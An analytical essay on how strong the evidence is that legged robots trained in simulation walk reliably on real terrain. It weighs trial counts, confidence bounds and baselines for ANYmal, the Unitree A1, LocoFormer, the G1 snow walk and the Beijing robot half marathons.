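The robot walked about as fast on moss as on a flat indoor floor, where its speed was around 0.4 metres per second. In vegetation it moved at a little over half its moss speed and used almost three times as much energy per metre. All these speeds are walking pace or slower, and running fast on sand would put much more load on the ground. Snow and running water appear in the photographs and films but not in the measurements.

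The main text does not give the number of outdoor trials or the distance the robot walked, so readers can't calculate a bound on the failure rate from "never failed". It is also unclear how the team chose the routes.

The comparison with the baseline is more informative. The baseline handled flat, open patches but failed frequently at loose branches, thick vegetation and mud. Both controllers ran on ANYmal robots in the same forest, so the motors and legs can't explain the difference. Even without counts, a difference between frequent failures and none is hard to attribute to chance. The comparison can't show which part of the new method was responsible, because the baseline has almost none of the same parts.

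### Four missions in an unfinished power plant

In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by a US military research agency, robots searched underground spaces for objects such as phones and backpacks. Nobody was allowed to touch a robot during a mission. At the Urban Circuit stage in February 2020, the policy drove two ANYmal-B robots in four 60-minute missions. Lee and colleagues reported "a zero failure rate throughout the competition".

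This result has a stated number of missions and a stated length, so it does support a bound. With n = 4, the formula for a clean record gives

1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 53%.

A policy that fails in half of its missions could still complete four without a failure. If failures are equally likely at any moment, counting hours instead of missions gives a finer measure. The chance of no failures in T hours is then e^(−rT), where r is the average number of failures per hour, and the 95% upper bound on r is about 3/T. For four hours of walking, that bound is one failure every 80 minutes. For eight hours, the total if both robots walked from start to finish in every mission, it is one every 2 hours and 40 minutes.

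The robots walked for less than eight hours. *CERBERUS* (2022), the competition team's own account, describes two of the four missions in detail. In one, the robot Badger explored until it reached a dead end, then stayed there because of a software bug. A person steered the other robot, Bear, down a flight of stairs, after which it "could not proceed further". In the other mission, Badger "got stuck on an obstacle and could not recover properly". Nobody could help it because it was out of radio contact.

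Whether the failure rate was zero depends on what counts as a failure, which Lee and colleagues don't define for the competition. They probably meant that the policy never let a robot fall over. *CERBERUS* supports this reading, since it attributes the poor recovery to the program that coordinated the mission. But a rescue team would count a permanently stuck robot as a failure. If Badger's case counts, there was one failure in four missions, and the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.6% to 81%.

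The blind policy also had support from software that used a laser scanner to map the ground. A small network marked areas the robot could not cross, and a safety module stopped the robot and backed it away when it headed for one. The missions therefore tested the policy on ground that had passed this filter, which would have tended to exclude the ground most likely to topple the robot.

The course was also a poor test of conditions never simulated. It was inside an unfinished nuclear power plant, with rigid floors and stairs. The steep staircase that Lee and colleagues single out has 18-centimetre rises and a slope of about 45 degrees, which makes its treads about 18 centimetres deep too. The simulated stairs had rises of up to 20 centimetres and treads of 10 to 50 centimetres, so the real staircase was within the training range. The missions are good evidence of zero-shot transfer over long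 periods, but little evidence of how the robot handles mud or snow.

They also fit a simpler explanation of why the policy did better than its predecessor. At the previous stage of the competition, in a mine in 2019, the team had used a model-based controller that chose footholds from a map. Slipping feet and bad sensor readings, such as those from puddles, corrupted the map and led the controller to make wrong moves that ended missions. A blind policy can't fail this way because it doesn't use a map. For the power plant, the team replaced both the controller and the depth sensor, and raised the walking speed from 0.2 to 0.45 metres per second.

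### Counted tests with steps and a payload

In indoor tests, Lee and colleagues counted how often the robot could get over a single step. In each trial they drove it straight at the step for ten seconds, and the trial succeeded if both the front and hind legs got over. They ran ten trials for each step height and controller. The policy did better than the baseline at stepping both up and down, and the baseline often fell after catching a foot on the edge. Ten trials are few for any single height, but a pattern that holds across several heights is stronger evidence.

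They then attached a 10-kilogram payload, 22.7% of the robot's total weight, and repeated the test. The policy still climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres, while the baseline could not climb any. On flat ground, the policy's average heading stayed within 10 degrees of the commanded direction with or without the load. The baseline's error reached about 30 degrees when it walked sideways.

Lee and colleagues note that this payload "was never simulated during training". The object itself wasn't, and the listed randomization doesn't include the robot's mass. But training did push the robot's body with external forces, and a 10-kilogram load is mostly a steady downward force of 98 newtons. The paper gives no range for the simulated pushes, so it is unclear whether any were that strong and lasted that long. A load also makes the body harder to speed up and slow down, which a push does not. The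 case resembles the packet of crisps under the puck, but here the training covered less of the physics.

In another test, the robot had to cross a wet whiteboard. The baseline controller slipped, swung its legs wildly and fell, while the trained policy kept walking in the commanded direction. The policy had trained on slippery hills, but not on this surface.

### Why practice on steps may help in mud

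The paper supports the explanation that a policy trained on hard ground copes with soft ground by responding to foot collisions. When a foot hits the edge of a step, the policy lifts it higher on the next swing and clears the step. On flat floor, the front feet rose at most 12.9 centimetres (left) and 13.6 centimetres (right). After hitting a 16.8-centimetre step, they rose to as much as 22.5 and 18.5 centimetres. The hind feet also rose higher once the front legs were on the step.

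The policy receives readings of joint angles, speeds and body motion, so it can detect a blocked foot only as a leg that is not where it should be. A branch across the shin or mud around the ankle has much the same effect, and lifting the foot is a sensible response to all three. Lee and colleagues showed that the robot responded this way even when an obstacle struck it halfway up the shin instead of at the toe. Conventional controllers often trigger such a reflex from a foot-contact signal, which a collision at the shin would not set off.

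As OpenAI had done with its robot hand, the researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct the simulator's hidden quantities from the policy's memory. They then ran this network on data from the real robot, where it represented the payload as a downward force and dense vegetation as a force against the direction of travel. On the wet whiteboard, the estimated friction dropped as soon as the first foot slipped and recovered about two seconds after the robot had left the board, a delay that matches the length of the policy's memory.

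This fits the idea that the policy handles a bush as a push from the front. But the separate network had learned to output only quantities that exist in the simulator, so it could not have represented a bush in any other way. A test of which past readings influence the height of the foot gives more direct evidence. While the robot was climbing the step, the policy was still highly sensitive to the joint readings from the moment of the collision, more than a second earlier.

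Lee and colleagues write that such reflexes "were not specified in any way during training". Nobody programmed the movement or its trigger, but the training encouraged them. The reward included a bonus for lifting each swinging foot above the surrounding ground, and the researchers designed the fields of blocks so that feet would get caught. The training did not include branches or mud, where the robot later used the same reflexes.

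That last inference is also the least tested, because the paper reports foot heights only for an indoor step, not for mud or undergrowth. The reflex also doesn't fully explain how the robot handles soft ground. Mud gives way under a loaded foot and then clings to it as it lifts. The clinging resembles a trapped foot, and the simulation represented slipperiness with low friction, but none of the simulated ground sank. On ground that sinks, ordinary feedback at the joints and the high built-in step may have mattered as much as anything the policy learned.

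Lee and colleagues tested in simulation how much memory contributed. They trained versions of the policy with memories of different lengths, five times each, and ran 100 trials per test. The length made little difference on smooth slopes but a large difference on steps, especially for the hind legs, which reach the edge after the front legs have met it. In another test, a sideways force of 50 newtons pushed the robot for five seconds as it walked. The policy with two seconds of memory drifted 35.5% less from its course than one with only a single snapshot.

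Lee and colleagues ran no matching ablation of randomization. They did not test a version trained with fixed friction or without pushes, either in the forest or on the simulated steps. They say they had tried the two established methods, realistic motor models and randomized physics, and found them "not sufficient to achieve robust locomotion on rough terrain". They credit memory, the teacher and the curriculum with the rest. Their results support this for simulated slopes and steps, where the version without a teacher could not walk at all. These experiments don't show how much randomization added in real mud, so the result is weak support for randomization as such, although people often cite it alongside the robot hand.

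### A successor that sees, and its hike

A blind robot has to find obstacles by bumping into them, so it walks cautiously. Lee and colleagues conceded that their blind robot will walk off a cliff if told to. Miki and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, added a map of the ground made from the robot's depth sensors. Such maps are often wrong outdoors because snow and tall grass look like solid obstacles and water may not register. The new policy learns how much to rely on the map. If a foot sinks through ground that the map shows as solid, the policy can give the map less weight and walk by feel, much as the blind one did.

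Miki and colleagues trained the policy on simulated maps with errors resembling those caused by snow and vegetation. They also randomized the robot's mass, which the earlier list had left out. The map errors probably improved the robot, but they weaken the claim that snow was never simulated, even though the simulator still had no soft ground. The blind policy used no map, so snow affected it only through physical forces.

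The main demonstration was a hike on the Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland. The robot covered 2.2 kilometres and climbed 120 metres in 78 minutes, about the time recommended for human hikers, and did not fall. It stopped while people refitted one of its shoes and changed its batteries.

The hike has a reported distance, unlike the forest walks of 2020, so readers can calculate a bound on the rate of falls. The robot did not fall in 2.2 kilometres, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1.4 falls per kilometre, or one every 730 metres, if falls are equally likely everywhere along the path. That is a modest guarantee for a mountain path. Miki and colleagues also reported that the robot did not fall in any of their deployments. Researchers later tested the policy much more harshly by using an algorithm to search for disturbances that make the robot fall.

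Some of the clearest evidence of the older, blind policy's limits comes from its comparison with the new one. On an indoor obstacle course, the blind policy got stuck, and people had to lift and push the robot past the obstacles. Miki and colleagues had a reason to show the old policy at its worst because they were presenting a new method, but several of them had built the old one and would have known how to run it properly. They also tested both policies on steps, again with ten trials for each height.

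### Where legs still get stuck

In September 2021, four ANYmal-C robots with the new policy competed in the final of the Subterranean Challenge, and their team won. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that the robots covered 240, 687, 311 and 500 metres, 1,738 in all. Miki and colleagues counted no falls, and the corresponding upper bound on the fall rate is one every 580 metres. The robots spent a combined 214 minutes on the course but were in operation for only about 104.

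The idle time had little to do with balance. A moving obstacle blocked the path behind one robot, which stayed trapped until the end because it had no radio contact. A second obstacle held up another robot until the supervisor redirected it. A third robot got caught on a scaffolding pole for tens of seconds. Delays in following its planned path had brought it so close to the pole that the pole vanished from its map. As in the power plant, planning software steered the robots away from the worst ground, including high rails and, at one point, a staircase.

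Two days earlier, in a preliminary run, a robot got a foot stuck in a railway track, kept trying to walk forward, and shut down when its motors drew too much current. The prize-round figures exclude this failure because it happened in a different run, but an estimate of how often the robot fails should include it. Miki and colleagues report that the policy also can't free a leg from a narrow hole and may step off the edge of a cliff. Lifting a foot gets it past a step or branch that blocks it from the front, but may not free it from a hole or groove, which can hold it from several sides.

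ANYmal robots have had this trouble in forests too. *Autonomous Forest Inventory with Legged Robots* (2024), which used them to measure trees, calls their locomotion controller robust but reports that they needed a safer way of dealing with branches and twigs to avoid falls and trapped legs. Its estimate that a robot could survey two hectares an hour assumes fairly clean forest without difficult ground vegetation. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), which followed five campaigns, reports that current four-legged robots can deal with many of the branches and much of the mud and undergrowth they met. It still recommends longer legs and a different foot for damp, dense undergrowth, especially in mixed forests in summer.

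## Counted trials with the Unitree A1 robot

Lee and colleagues reported that ANYmal never failed in the forest, but did not say how many times it walked there. A year later, Kumar and colleagues tested the much smaller A1 on similar ground and published a success rate for each surface, including those where the robot sometimes failed. They also compared their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, with plain dynamics randomization, but only in simulation.

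### How the policy learns to estimate its surroundings

In simulation, the program knows the conditions exactly. It describes them with 17 numbers: three for the load and its position, one for the strength of each of the 12 motors, one for friction, and one for the height of the ground near the feet. A small network, the encoder, compresses these 17 numbers into eight, and the base policy uses the eight to choose the next joint targets:

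z = encoder(17 conditions)

joint targets = base policy(current state, previous targets, z).

The encoder and the base policy train together by reinforcement learning, so the eight numbers come to encode whatever information helps the robot walk. The reward favours moving forward at up to 0.35 metres per second and penalizes wasted effort, hard footfalls and jerky movement. Unlike ANYmal's policy, this one has no built-in stepping motion to correct. Training ran for 1.2 billion simulated steps, which took about a day on a desktop computer.

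On the real robot, where the 17 numbers are unknown, the adaptation module replaces the encoder. This is the network that condenses half a second of motion into the eight numbers. For every moment of a simulated run, the program compares the estimate with the encoder's output and reduces

loss = ‖estimated z − true z‖².

In this stage the simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates, which are poor at first. The module therefore learns from stumbles as well as steady walking, much as ANYmal's student policy did.

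The conditions also change during a run, whereas Peng and colleagues kept the puck's friction fixed until each run ended. At each step, the program redraws the conditions with a probability of 0.004, or about once every 2.5 seconds. A load can therefore appear in mid-stride, which gives the policy practice at detecting changes.

In one demonstration in the supplement by Kumar and colleagues, someone throws a 5-kilogram sandbag onto the walking robot's back. The body dips and recovers, some of the eight numbers jump, and the knee torque settles at a higher level. This is less surprising than it looks, because training had covered loads of up to 6 kilograms and sudden changes of load, and only the impact of the bag was new.

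### Outdoor success rates without a trial count

The robot walked on sand, mud and hiking trails, through tall grass and a bush, and down a mud pile without a failure. It succeeded in 70% of trials walking down the steps of a hiking trail, and in 80% on a pile of cement and a pile of pebbles, both on ground that sloped steeply sideways. Kumar and colleagues attribute some failures to sudden drops on the stairs and to rocks that blocked several legs at once.

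Neither the paper nor its supplement gives the number of outdoor trials. The doctoral thesis *Rapid Adaptation for Robot Control* (Kumar, 2023) repeats the percentages in a chapter on the same experiments but does not give the number either.

If the 70% success rate is exact, the number of stair trials was a multiple of ten, and if the 80% rate is exact, the number of trials behind it was a multiple of five. At the smallest possible counts, seven successes in ten give an exact 95% interval of 35% to 93%, and four in five give 28% to 99%. A rate of 100% doesn't narrow down the number of trials, because any number could produce it.

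Reporting the failures still makes the other results more believable, because a team that wanted only clean records could have left out the stairs. But reporting them doesn't show how the team chose each stretch of ground. Kumar and colleagues openly label the films on their project page "Selected Outdoor Runs" and "Selected Indoor Runs".

Yang's announcement for Berkeley, *New AI Strategy Enables Robots to Rapidly Adapt to Real-world Environments*, included the 70% and 80% figures. Aupperlee (2021), in Carnegie Mellon's announcement, reported that robots with the method "outperformed competing systems" and mentioned no failures.

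A success rate also leaves out how the robot succeeded. Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision*, trained a different blind policy for the A1 to compare with one that used a camera. The blind robot got down a staircase in every trial, but only by falling onto each step and catching itself, and its right hind leg came out of its joint during the tests. It never finished climbing the stairs. Kumar and colleagues don't describe how the robot moved in the trials that gave their 70% success rate, so it is unclear how hard it landed.

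### Five trials per test indoors

In indoor tests, Kumar and colleagues compared three controllers on the same robot: the full method, the base policy without its adaptation module, and the controller that Unitree supplies with the A1. They ran five trials of each controller on each test. The tests included a 1.8-metre walk over uneven foam, a 60-centimetre walk over a memory-foam mattress, a 6-degree incline, steps up of 6 and 8 centimetres, and a step down of 15 centimetres.

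| Test | Full method | Without adaptation | Unitree's controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven foam | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Mattress and incline | 100% on both | 0–20% | 100% on both |
| Three steps | 60–100% | 0–40% | 20–80% |

These rates come from the numbers printed in the results figure, as Kumar reproduces it. They conflict with the figure's caption, which gives the full method 100% on the uneven foam and 80% on the step down. The method's three step results in the figure are 100%, 100% and 60%. According to the caption, Unitree's controller failed on the uneven foam, but in the only result that fits this, the full method scored 80%, not 100%. The discrepancy amounts to a trial or two, but with five trials per result, each trial changes the rate by 20 percentage points.

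Take a perfect result. The upper end of the exact 95% interval is 100%. The lower end is the success rate p at which five successes in a row would have a chance of 2.5%:

p⁵ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/5) = 0.48.

Five successes in five trials are therefore compatible with a robot that succeeds only about half the time. Comparisons within a single test are also uncertain. Even on the foam, where the full method succeeded four times and Unitree's controller once, a gap that large would arise by chance in about one comparison in five. Across all six tests, the full method succeeded in 27 of 30 trials and Unitree's controller in 19 of 30, a difference that would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The full method was probably better overall, but there are too few trials to tell by how much on any particular surface.

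The weakest results are even less certain because, to protect the robot, the team stopped after two trials and recorded a failure when a method "drastically failed" at a task. A controller that succeeds half the time would fail two trials in a row one time in four, but five in a row only one time in 32. The team had no rule for stopping after two successes. It also had to judge which failures were drastic, presumably knowing which controller was running. The precaution is sensible, but a 0% in the figure may rest on only two trials, and the figure doesn't mark which ones do.

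Unitree's controller is also an awkward baseline for a question about randomization, because it plans forces from equations and wasn't trained in simulation. As with ANYmal's baseline, a win over it can't show which part of the policy's training mattered. Both controllers crossed the mattress every time, so the trained policy showed no advantage on soft ground, the clearest physical effect that the simulator lacked.

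In *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021) taught an A1 to step sideways on flat simulated ground and then put it on a 4-centimetre memory-foam mattress. Before it had practised there, the policy tended to twitch violently and fall, as it also did on carpet and on a doormat with crevices. This doesn't conflict with the earlier success at walking forwards on foam, because stepping sideways takes more careful balance, but it does show that success on foam depends on what the robot is asked to do.

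In another test, the team poured oil on a plastic sheet and wrapped the robot's feet in plastic. With the full method, the robot crossed in 90% of runs. Five trials can't produce a 90% success rate, so the team must have run more, probably ten or a multiple of ten. If there were ten, the confidence interval is 55% to nearly 100%. In one run that Kumar and colleagues analysed, two of the eight numbers changed when the feet began to slip and stayed changed after the gait had recovered, while the robot was still on the oil. This is good evidence that the module detected the slip, though it comes from only one run.

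### A load twice the training maximum

The robot also walked three metres with 12 kilograms on its back, twice the heaviest load in training. Kumar and colleagues describe the success rate at that weight as high, again over five trials. Unitree advertises a maximum of 5 kilograms for its own controller, which carried somewhat more but began to sag and fall at around 8. Without the adaptation module, the base policy rarely fell under heavy loads, but above 8 kilograms it stopped moving forward.

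Including the robot's own 12 kilograms, the legs supported up to 18 kilograms in training and 24 in this test, so doubling the maximum payload increased the total load by only a third. Training also weakened the motors to as little as 90% of their normal strength. If torque falls in proportion, carrying 18 kilograms on the weakest motors is as demanding as carrying 20 on normal ones, and the policy extrapolated about 20% beyond the hardest case in training.

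Simulated tests in the supplement support the result with many more runs, 100 per setting for each of three separately trained policies. They extend the load to 15 kilograms and lower the friction coefficient to 0.0125, a quarter of the training minimum. The full method did best among the methods that were not given the true conditions. A likely reason is that a heavier load makes the joints lag further behind their targets, and the module had already learned to detect a smaller lag at 6 kilograms. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

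### Adaptation compared with plain randomization

The main simulated comparison included a policy trained with the same randomization but without the eight numbers, so that it had to find one way of walking for all conditions. Kumar and colleagues trained each method three times and tested each resulting policy in 1,000 runs:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Base policy given the true conditions | 76.2% |
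| Full method, with adaptation | 73.5% |
| Plain randomization | 62.4% |
| Estimating the 17 conditions directly | 56.5% |
| Base policy without the adaptation module | 52.1% |
| Searching for the best eight numbers by trial runs | 41.7% |

Adaptation added 11.1 percentage points to plain randomization. Knowing the conditions perfectly would have added 13.8, so adapting from half a second of motion achieved about four-fifths of the possible gain. Each figure comes from 3,000 runs, so luck in the test runs can't explain the difference. Luck in training might explain some of it, since each method had only three trained policies and the table omits the spread between them. That omission is common. He and Xu graded 185 claims about transfer in robot learning and found that only 15 came with both a controlled comparison and a measure of spread.

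The test conditions went only slightly beyond those used in training. Motor strength, for example, ranged from 88% to 122% instead of 90% to 110%. Because the team widened every range at once, most test runs probably had at least one value outside its training range. If the program drew each value evenly and independently, about nine in ten runs did. But many of these values made little difference or even helped. Stronger motors make walking easier, and a foot that already grips at a friction coefficient of 4.5 hardly benefits from 6. The table therefore measures performance at the edges of the training ranges and provides little evidence about how the robot handles mud.

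The conditions also changed about once a second, 2.5 times as often as in training. This favours methods that adapt quickly. Kumar and colleagues blame the frequent changes for the poor result of the last method in the table, which needed 40,000 steps of trial runs to adapt.

The comparison shows what adaptation adds to randomization, but not what randomization itself contributed, because every learned policy in the table trained on varied conditions. No one ran the plain randomized policy on the real robot, again to avoid damage. The closest substitute tested there was the base policy without its adaptation module, and it did very badly indoors. But that policy had learned to rely on eight numbers and was run without a proper estimate of them. In simulation it did about ten points worse than plain randomization, so its indoor failures probably exaggerate the benefit of adaptation.

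### What the robot had and had not met in training

Kumar and colleagues stress that the robot succeeded despite "never having seen unstable or sinking ground, obstructive vegetation or stairs" in training. Elsewhere in the paper, they speculate about why the method works. One of their suggestions is that the situations in training "should encompass what the robot will encounter in the real world". Both statements can be true only if training covered the forces that mud or a bush exerts on the robot without containing mud or a bush. For some of the tests this is plausible:

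| Test | Closest thing in training | What was absent |
|---|---|---|
| 12-kilogram load | Loads of up to 6 kilograms | The value |
| Oily patch | Friction down to 0.05 | The object; the real friction is unknown |
| Trail stairs | Rigid, randomly uneven ground | The object, and perhaps drops of that height |
| Mattress, sand, mud | Uneven ground, low friction | The physical effect of sinking |
| Tall vegetation | Bumps that catch the feet | The physical effect of tangling and bending |
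| Cement and pebble piles | Uneven ground that stays in place | The physical effect of loose material |

The load is the only condition that the team measured and found to be outside the training range. Vegetation is a stronger example of an unsimulated condition for the A1 than for ANYmal, because the variations listed for the A1's training don't include pushes on the robot. ANYmal's training did include them, and its policy seemed to treat a bush as a push from the front.

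The success rates don't follow this ranking. The robot had its lowest outdoor success rate on the trail stairs, which the simulator could have represented exactly, as rigid blocks, and it never failed on sand or mud, which the simulator could not represent. The difficulty of a surface for a small blind robot evidently depends on more than whether the simulator could model it. The 100% rate on sand may mean that the policy generalizes well, or that walking slowly on sand is not very difficult. The outdoor tests can't show which, because they included no other controller.

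Smith and colleagues tested more directly how a policy performs in conditions outside its training. They built their own version of Rapid Motor Adaptation and trained it in simulation with randomized mass, friction and motor strength, but only on flat ground. It did well in ten simulated worlds with similar flat ground, but its performance dropped sharply on rugged ground and on ground far more slippery than any in training. Smith and colleagues were promoting a rival method that keeps learning after deployment, and they deliberately chose conditions outside the training range. Because they trained their version without the uneven ground that Kumar and colleagues had used, the result doesn't show how the original policy would have performed. It shows that an adaptation module can't be relied on to recognize conditions unlike those it was trained on, and that the uneven simulated ground may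 have been essential to the original policy's outdoor results.

Agarwal and colleagues, who include three of the original team's four members, reached a similar view after their own tests with the A1. They write that when the real terrain differs too much from the simulated terrain, the only remedy with this approach is to add the situation to the simulator and retrain.

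## Company demonstrations and public races in 2025 and 2026

Kumar and colleagues published success rates for the A1's outdoor walks but no trial counts. Many later claims of robustness were made in videos that included neither. The maker chooses which runs to film and which videos to publish, so viewers can't tell how many runs failed. Since 2025, humanoid robots, which have arms and walk on two legs, have also competed in public in Beijing, where spectators saw some robots fall and others finish.

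### Walking with locked or missing limbs

The A1's policy used half a second of past motion and controlled one model of robot. Deepak Pathak and Ananye Agarwal, who had worked with the A1, later extended the idea at the company Skild AI. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) describes a single policy trained on 100,000 simulated robots that a program generated at random, none of them a copy of a robot on the market. The robots had two or four legs, with or without wheels, and their proportions, masses, joint limits and motor responses varied widely.

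The policy's memory reaches back about 18 seconds and survives a fall. In training, each simulated robot could make several attempts in a row, and the reward counted all of them:

total reward = reward in attempt 1 + reward in attempt 2 + … + reward in attempt k.

An early fall can be worthwhile if it reveals something about the robot's body that helps in later attempts. This is still zero-shot transfer, because the network no longer changes on a real robot and anything the policy infers about the body is held in its memory.

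The team then altered real robots in ways that it had left out of training:

| Change | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| One knee of a four-legged robot locked by software | Tipped forward, then walked on three legs after 2–3 seconds |
| Lower legs cut off | Stepped in place, then walked after 7–8 seconds |
| Stilts attached to the legs | Took a few unsteady steps, then walked |
| Wheels locked by software | Switched from rolling to walking |
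| Four-legged robot started upright on its hind legs | Fell at first, then walked on the third attempt |

An advantage of these tests over a walk through mud is that the team knew none of the training robots had three legs, because it wrote the program that generated those robots. But a rigid-body simulator can represent every change in the table, so none involves physics that the simulator lacked. Some changes may also have been close to training conditions, since a knee with very narrow joint limits behaves much like a locked one, and the paper gives no range for those limits.

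Liu and colleagues measured their policy's performance only in simulation. They tested it on models of ten real robots, including the A1 and ANYmal, in 1,000 randomized worlds each. The score was the distance covered towards a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy averaged 0.96, and policies trained separately for each robot averaged 0.99. A policy with a simpler kind of memory averaged only 0.37, although it had trained on the same random bodies. Varied training was not enough without a network that could use it. The team did not test the same network with narrower randomization.

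They give no trial counts or success rates for the real robots. They also don't report simulated trials with locked knees or missing legs, although running thousands of them would have taken little compute. OpenAI had run simulated trials of its robot hand with disabled joints.

The robot that walked on its third attempt shows why counts matter. Liu and colleagues attribute its success to what the policy remembered from the earlier falls, but a policy that learned nothing and had a one-in-three chance each time would still succeed within three attempts 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³ = 0.70). The simulated results are better evidence of learning across attempts. Five seconds of practice raised the average score on TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankle joints, from 0.87 to 0.96.

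Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025), which presents the films to the public, also reports for comparison that a robot with its lower legs missing flipped over when run by a controller trained for a single robot. That is the right kind of baseline, but the company doesn't say how many attempts it made with either controller.

### A humanoid on a snowfield at −47.4°C

On 2 February 2026 Unitree, which also makes the A1, announced that its G1 humanoid had walked autonomously at −47.4°C, and called this a world first. The post, reproduced in Robotic Gizmos' *Robot Autonomous Walking in −47.4C*, gives a count of 130,000 steps and the coordinates of a snowfield in Altay, in north-west China. According to the Hangzhou government's *CMG features robot in promo for 2026 Milano Cortina Winter Olympics* (2026), the broadcaster China Media Group used the walk in a promotional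 video, for which the robot's footprints drew the logo of the Games.

The cold mainly tested the equipment. Heise's *Humanoid robot Unitree G1 trudges through ice and snow at -47.4 °C* reports that the robot wore a thermal jacket and had insulated batteries, plastic covers over sensitive joints, and plastic film around its feet and lower legs. Satellite positioning kept it on its route, which helps a robot draw a logo but not stay upright. The positioning was accurate to about a centimetre, according to Ngo (2026) in *China’s humanoid robot becomes first in the world to take 130,000 steps*.

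The walking policy still had to handle the snow. Unitree didn't say in its post how deep or firm the snow was, how it trained the policy, or whether the training included soft ground. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the snow was outside the simulated conditions, or in what sense.

Heise reports that the G1 in this film completed all 130,000 steps in one go and without failure, a larger count than most films give. If each step were an independent trial, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/130,000, or about one fall in 43,000 steps. However, one robot took all the steps on one field measuring 186 by 100 metres, so they are good evidence about that field but weak evidence about snow in general. At two steps a second the walk would have taken 18 hours, so "in one go" probably includes stops to change or charge the batteries. The number of earlier attempts is unknown.

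eWeek's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Eyes Mount Everest After 6,000-Meter Climb* gives a more candid account of another G1, which an expedition took up a mountain to about 6,000 metres. The robot walked by itself on slopes of less than 30 degrees. People carried it over steeper ground and took it apart to move it between camps, which a film of the gentle slopes alone would not have shown.

### Obstacles larger than those in training

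University laboratories also publish films, often alongside careful measurements. Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026), in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, trained one policy to walk, trot, gallop and jump with 11 gaits on a simulated Unitree Go1. Linked oscillators, one for each leg, enforce the rhythm of the chosen gait. The policy sets the size and speed of the steps and the body's height. Unlike ANYmal's blind policy, it also receives a map of the ground ahead.

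For every gait, the researchers sent 100 simulated robots over each of seven kinds of terrain used in training, at five levels of difficulty and four speeds, for a total of 154,000 runs. Most gaits succeeded nearly every time on slopes, stairs, gaps and rough ground. Success rates were lower on courses of mixed blocks, where robots fell if they met a block off-centre.

For obstacles beyond the training range, Bellegarda and Ijspeert give sizes instead of success rates:

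| Test | Training maximum | Largest shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, simulated robot | 0.55 m | 0.8 m |
| Gap, real robot | 0.55 m | 0.7 m |
| Stair height, simulated robot | 0.25 m | 0.4 m |
| Wall, simulated robot | 0.5 m | 0.55 m |
| Height of the lifted foot, simulated robot | 0.12 m | 0.24 m |

The evidence for these results, and for an artificial limping gait in which three legs move together and the fourth moves opposite to them, is supplementary video. These are clear cases of values outside the training range, and anyone can check them by measuring. The researchers do not report how often the robot got across. In a supplementary table, they describe the work as having "quantified success beyond training terrain difficulty", but the quantity is the size of the obstacle. They note in the same table that an earlier project with ANYmal had measured success rates at up to 120% of its maximum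 training difficulty.

Sending another 100 simulated robots over the 0.8-metre gap would have taken little extra work. Testing wider and wider gaps would have been even more useful, because it would have shown the widest gap the robot could cross. Repeated jumps could damage the real robot, so the lack of a success rate is easier to excuse there.

The paper also provides limited evidence about randomization. Its training details list varied terrain, random changes of gait and a sideways or forward shove every 15 seconds, but no variation in friction or mass. Bellegarda and Ijspeert mention mud, snow and water only as terrains they have not yet addressed.

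### The case for publishing films without rates

Makers can reply that they offered their films as evidence of what a robot can do, not how often it succeeds. Their wording often supports this. Skild AI calls its films a "showcase", and Unitree claimed a first, which requires only one success. Skild AI's films also show that a policy can find a way to walk after the robot loses all four lower legs, which someone might reasonably have doubted.

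The reply doesn't cover everything the makers write, though. Liu and colleagues write that robots with such a policy "are likely to continue to function" after "the loss of a limb or worse". "Likely" is a claim about how often the robots keep functioning, so it needs a count of the trials in which they did and didn't. That count was feasible, because once the legs were off, each further trial needed only about half a minute of walking.

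Skild AI itself criticizes robot videos. Its announcement says that films shot "under clean, controlled conditions" create an "illusion of competence", which ends when something unexpected happens. The company responds by filming robots under harsher conditions, which makes the test harder, but it still chooses which run to show. Skild AI's *One Model, Any Scenario* describes a humanoid walking through parks and streets and up fire escapes that it "had never seen before". This is the weakest sense of "never simulated", because it would be true of any robot on its first visit to a place.

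### The Beijing half marathons

A race, like the DARPA competition that ANYmal robots entered, fixes the start and the course in advance. A team can't discard a run because it went badly. The first half marathon for humanoid robots took place in Beijing on 19 April 2025, and the second exactly a year later:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 21 robots | Over 100 teams |
| Finishers | 6 | 47 |
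| Share that finished | 29% | Just over 45% |
| Winner's time | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s |

The 2025 figures come from Smithsonian Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Just Raced Alongside Human Runners in a World-First Half-Marathon*. Xinhua (2026) also counts six finishers, but out of 20 teams. Bloomberg's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) gives four because it counts only those that finished within the four-hour limit. The 2026 total of 47 finishers comes from Our China Story's *Humanoid robots breaks human marathon record!* and is less well supported, since China Daily (2026) confirms a record completion rate but doesn't give the number.

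The winning time fell by more than two-thirds, while the share of finishers rose much less. With only 21 starters in 2025, chance alone would produce a difference in completion this large in about one comparison in five. The fields also differed, because most of the 2026 teams were new. The results clearly show that the best robots became much faster, but they are weak evidence that a typical entrant became more reliable. Films of only the two winners would make the year's progress look greater than the full results do.

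At the 2025 half marathon for humanoid robots in Beijing, one robot fell at the starting line, another lost its head, and a third collapsed and broke into pieces. Operators followed their robots closely. TechNode's *Beijing hosts world’s first half marathon for humanoid robots* (2025) reports that teams could change batteries, or send in a backup robot for a 10-minute penalty. Teams that finished had therefore not always used a single robot. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, needed three battery changes.

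Robots also fell in 2026. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported that one robot fell at the start and another bumped into a barrier. According to China Daily's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half marathon* (2026), the winning robot, made by the smartphone company Honor, hit a barricade and fell in the final sprint, and finished only after staff had attended to it. The robot still beat the human world record, so the impression a film gives of its run depends on which part is shown. News reports describe such incidents individually but don't give the total number of falls or of times people helped.

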